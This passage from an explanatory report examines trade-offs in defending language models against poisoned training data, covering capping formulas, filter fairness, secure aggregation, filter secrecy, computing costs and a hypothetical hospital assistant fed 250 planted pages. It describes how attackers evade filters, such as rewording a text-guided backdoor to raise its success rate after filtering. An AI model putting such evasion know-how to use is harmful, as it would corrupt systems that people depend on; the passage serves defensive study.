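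*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on language tasks support Feldman's argument, but also that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, discarding those examples would do more harm than Feldman's calculation implies.

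Training with differential privacy strictly limits how much any one item can change the model. This is meant to keep the model from revealing personal data, but it can also make the model less accurate. Feldman cites 2017 results in which accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He argues that such losses can be disproportionately large for less common groups.

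### Choosing a cap

A system can cap extreme items instead of ignoring them. Suppose it estimates an average from values whose typical size is 1, and reduces every value above $t$ to $t$. The chance that an honest value exceeds a large number $u$ is about $u^{-q}$, so a larger $q$ makes extremes rarer. Halder and colleagues use this set-up to work out how much honest information a cap destroys and how much poison it lets through.

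The cap removes the part of the honest average that lies above $t$, which is about

$$\int_t^\infty u^{-q}\,du = \frac{t^{-(q-1)}}{q-1}$$

At a poison rate of $\varepsilon$, each poisoned value can count for at most $t$, so together they can shift the average by about $\varepsilon t$. Leaving out constants, the total error is

$$t^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon t$$

Raising the cap saves honest information but admits more poison. The best compromise is roughly where the two terms are equal, which gives $t = \varepsilon^{-1/q}$ and an error of about

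$$\varepsilon \times \varepsilon^{-1/q} = \varepsilon^{(q-1)/q}$$

With $q = 3$ and a poison rate of 0.1%, the best cap is about 10 and the error about 1%. The table shows how much depends on the tail:

| $q$ | Best cap | Error at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2% |

The same amount of poisoned data does about 50 times as much damage at the top of the table as at the bottom, because the system has to allow for extreme values in genuine data. The error also falls more slowly than the poison rate. With $q = 3$, a tenfold cut in that rate reduces the error by a factor of only 4.6.

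All this assumes that each subject has plenty of honest data to dilute the poison. In that case the average squared error is the square of the figure above, or about 0.01% for $q = 3$. Halder and colleagues show that the result changes when each subject has only a few honest items. A single poisoned item can then produce an error of about $t$ on its subject, which adds $\varepsilon t^2$ to the average squared error, while the cap itself adds about $t^{-q}$. The best cap leaves

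$$\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$$

which is about 1.6%, or roughly 160 times as much. The poison's part of that error falls entirely on the few subjects it reached.

These formulas come from a simplified model, and Halder and colleagues offer the link to language models only as a hypothesis. An operator would also have to choose the cap without knowing $\varepsilon$, and perhaps without knowing $q$.

### Whose writing the filters remove

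Most of the evidence on fairness comes from filters for quality, language or offensive content, not filters for poisoned data. It is still relevant because developers rely on the same filters to keep poisoned data out, and the text that passes them becomes the standard for judging what is unusual.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on web text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American text. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered dataset and 0.0009% in a strictly filtered one, a 200-fold difference. These shares are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts that software had labeled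 as such. The stricter dataset also keeps only educational pages, so subject matter probably explains part of the gap.

What filters remove can also depend on writers' wealth and location. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that a filter like the one used for GPT-3 favoured writing from cities and from areas with better-educated people and more expensive homes. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One filter, which checked for English, removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages mixed languages. Quality filters also gave slightly lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations.

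But the filters didn't always favour the powerful. Contrary to their expectations, Lucy and colleagues found that individuals did better than organisations. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

Filters for offensive content can remove text about a group as well as text by it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences flagged by at least one of four such filters. A list of banned sexual terms accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, although the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

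The best evidence of how much clean data a poison filter removes comes from Li and colleagues, who ran TraceGuard on an equal mixture of four unpoisoned sets of captioned images. It removed 41% of the images from Conceptual Captions but only 6% of those from one of the other sets. When they ran it on Conceptual Captions alone, it removed 5%. Mixing the Conceptual Captions images with the other sets therefore made the filter about eight times as likely to remove them.

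A developer could adjust the filter so that every source loses the same share of its data, but attackers would then have a reason to imitate whichever source the filter treated most leniently. To equalize losses across groups of people, the developer would have to know who wrote what, which many contributors would rather not reveal.

### Privacy against traceability

The conflict is strongest in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their records. Each participant calculates a change to the model, called an update, and sends it to a server that combines the updates. But an update can reveal something about the records used to calculate it, so many systems add secure aggregation, which reveals only the total of the updates to the server.

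Suppose three hospitals have updates of 2, 3 and 40. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the first and second choose 17, the second and third choose 8, and the first and third choose 5, the server receives

$$2+17+5=24, \qquad 3-17+8=-6, \qquad 40-8-5=27$$

The random numbers cancel, so the total is still 45. But the server can't see that one hospital sent 40, so it can't take the median or look for participants who act alike.

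*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust ways of combining updates usually assume that the server can see those updates raw or only lightly processed. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a compromise called FedGT, which borrows from group testing, where pooled blood samples are tested to find the infected ones. For example, a server could arrange nine hospitals in a three-by-three grid and learn only the total for each row and column. If one row and one column looked wrong, the server would suspect the hospital where they crossed. Two attackers in different rows and columns would produce four suspects, two of them innocent. A small poisoned update might not show up in any total.

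Participants could also use cryptography to prove, without revealing the updates, that the server excluded outliers correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) examines whether a system can do this fast enough to be practical and still resist poisoning.

Privacy measures don't always help the attacker, because differential privacy limits the influence of a poisoned record as strictly as that of an honest one. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows.

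### Secret filters and closed data

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret, so that attackers can't easily design poisoned data to get past them. Li and colleagues' tests suggest that the value of secrecy depends heavily on the attack. When attackers who knew how the TraceGuard filter worked varied the wording of the Text-Guided Backdoor, the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Varying the wording didn't help two other attacks evade the filter.

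Secrecy also creates problems inside a company. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no employee understands the whole filtering process, but they acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who did understand it.

When a company keeps its data filter secret, outsiders can't check it for unfairness. Lucy and colleagues could study only filters that developers had described in enough detail to copy, and they say that leading commercial models often lack such documentation. If a secret filter removed most writing in some dialect, the people who write in it could not find out. One compromise is to let independent auditors run the filter on samples they choose and publish the removal rates, but not the code. The company should limit how many samples the auditors can test, because anyone who can test unlimited text can learn to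 evade the filter.

A company that licenses articles from publishers gets text that strangers can't easily edit, and it has someone to hold responsible if the text is bad. Developers who can't pay for licences have to use public data, and they often use the same public data. The English web text for *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, came from several overlapping selections of Common Crawl, two of which were made with the same classifier for educational pages. An error by such a classifier can let a poisoned page into every model that relies on it, or keep an honest page out of all of them. The official advice to avoid web data that one can't check would therefore hurt small developers most. Shared datasets with published hashes and several different filters would help them, but someone would have to pay for the upkeep.

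### Computing time

Some protections require a developer to train the same model many times. Feldman and Zhang estimated that measuring memorisation directly for 50,000 items would take millions of training runs, while their method needed 2,000 to 4,000. They tried retraining only the last layer of the network, which was much faster but failed completely to find the memorised items. Voting among separately trained models shifts much of the computation from training to use.

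Screening data with a language model takes less computing than repeated training, but still a lot. Processing a token takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train the same model on it. If the screening model is as large as the model being trained and rejects 70% of the pages, it must process more than three times as much text as training uses, so screening takes slightly more computing than the training itself.

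Training a small model to imitate the judge, as described earlier, is much cheaper. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu did this with about 450,000 pages graded by a 70-billion-parameter judge. That is less than one in 20,000 pages of a ten-billion-page crawl. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports nearly the same accuracy for Arabic with 100,000 graded pages. But both small models scored only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the judge's grades. Those grades also measured educational value, not whether a page was poisoned.

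Quality filtering can improve a model enough to justify the effort, as it did in both of these projects. But *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes it as an open question when such filters help, and reports that the makers of one large dataset left them out and used more computing to remove duplicates.

A filter built to catch poisoned data brings no such benefit if nobody attacks. TraceGuard took about 30 to 54 minutes to process 100,000 image-text pairs. At that rate, a billion pairs would take about 200 to 375 days on the same hardware. A developer could shorten this by dividing the work among many machines.

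### One medical assistant

Suppose a group of hospitals runs an assistant that answers doctors' questions. Every week it collects 100,000 web pages, adds them to the documents it searches, and fine-tunes its model on them. This week an attacker has planted 250 pages claiming that a certain supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. An honest page from a small specialist clinic is the only one to warn that a standard drug is dangerous for people with a rare enzyme disorder.

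| Approach | What it stops | What it misses | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the origin | Pages changed since someone checked them; domains with suspicious new owners | False claims from a source with accurate records | Hashes, dates and ownership records | Honest pages that have changed; contributors' privacy |
| Weight the sources | Most of the influence of unreliable sites | A few false claims on a site with a good record | Trusted medical data to compare sources with | Influence for new and small sources, including the clinic |
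| Screen the data | Repeated wording; claims that contradict established facts | Fluent, varied claims on subjects the reference doesn't cover | A reference the attacker can't edit; staff to review flags | Honest pages, more from some groups than others; computing time |
| Limit the influence of each item | Claims found in only a few of the documents on a subject | Claims that dominate a subject with few documents | Several independent honest documents | True facts that have only one source; slower answers |
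| Test and repair | Harmful changes in answers to the test questions | Hidden triggers and subjects nobody tests | Trusted questions, saved versions and a record of each week's pages | Doctors' time; useful updates lost in a rollback |

Several of these protections would count against the clinic's page because it comes from a little-known source, says something unusual and has no support elsewhere. A rule that required three independent websites to agree would block the page, but might accept the supplement claim if the attacker had spread the 250 pages across enough domains. That rule would harm patients with the disorder, who would probably never learn that the assistant had discarded the warning.

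Human review could restore the page, but the hospitals can't review every flagged page. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of honest pages would flag about 5,000 of them a week. At two minutes each, reading them would take 167 hours, more than four full-time jobs. If doctors read only the flagged pages that would change the assistant's advice on whether a drug is safe, they might have 60 to read, which would take two hours.

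For those pages, the hospitals could also treat warnings differently from reassurances. The assistant could show doctors the clinic's warning straight away, marked as unconfirmed and linked to its source, but keep it out of the model's training data until someone had contacted the clinic. It would hold back any new claim that a combination of drugs or supplements was safe until a pharmacist had approved it. An attacker could still plant false warnings to frighten doctors away from a useful drug, so the pharmacists would have to check warnings quickly too.
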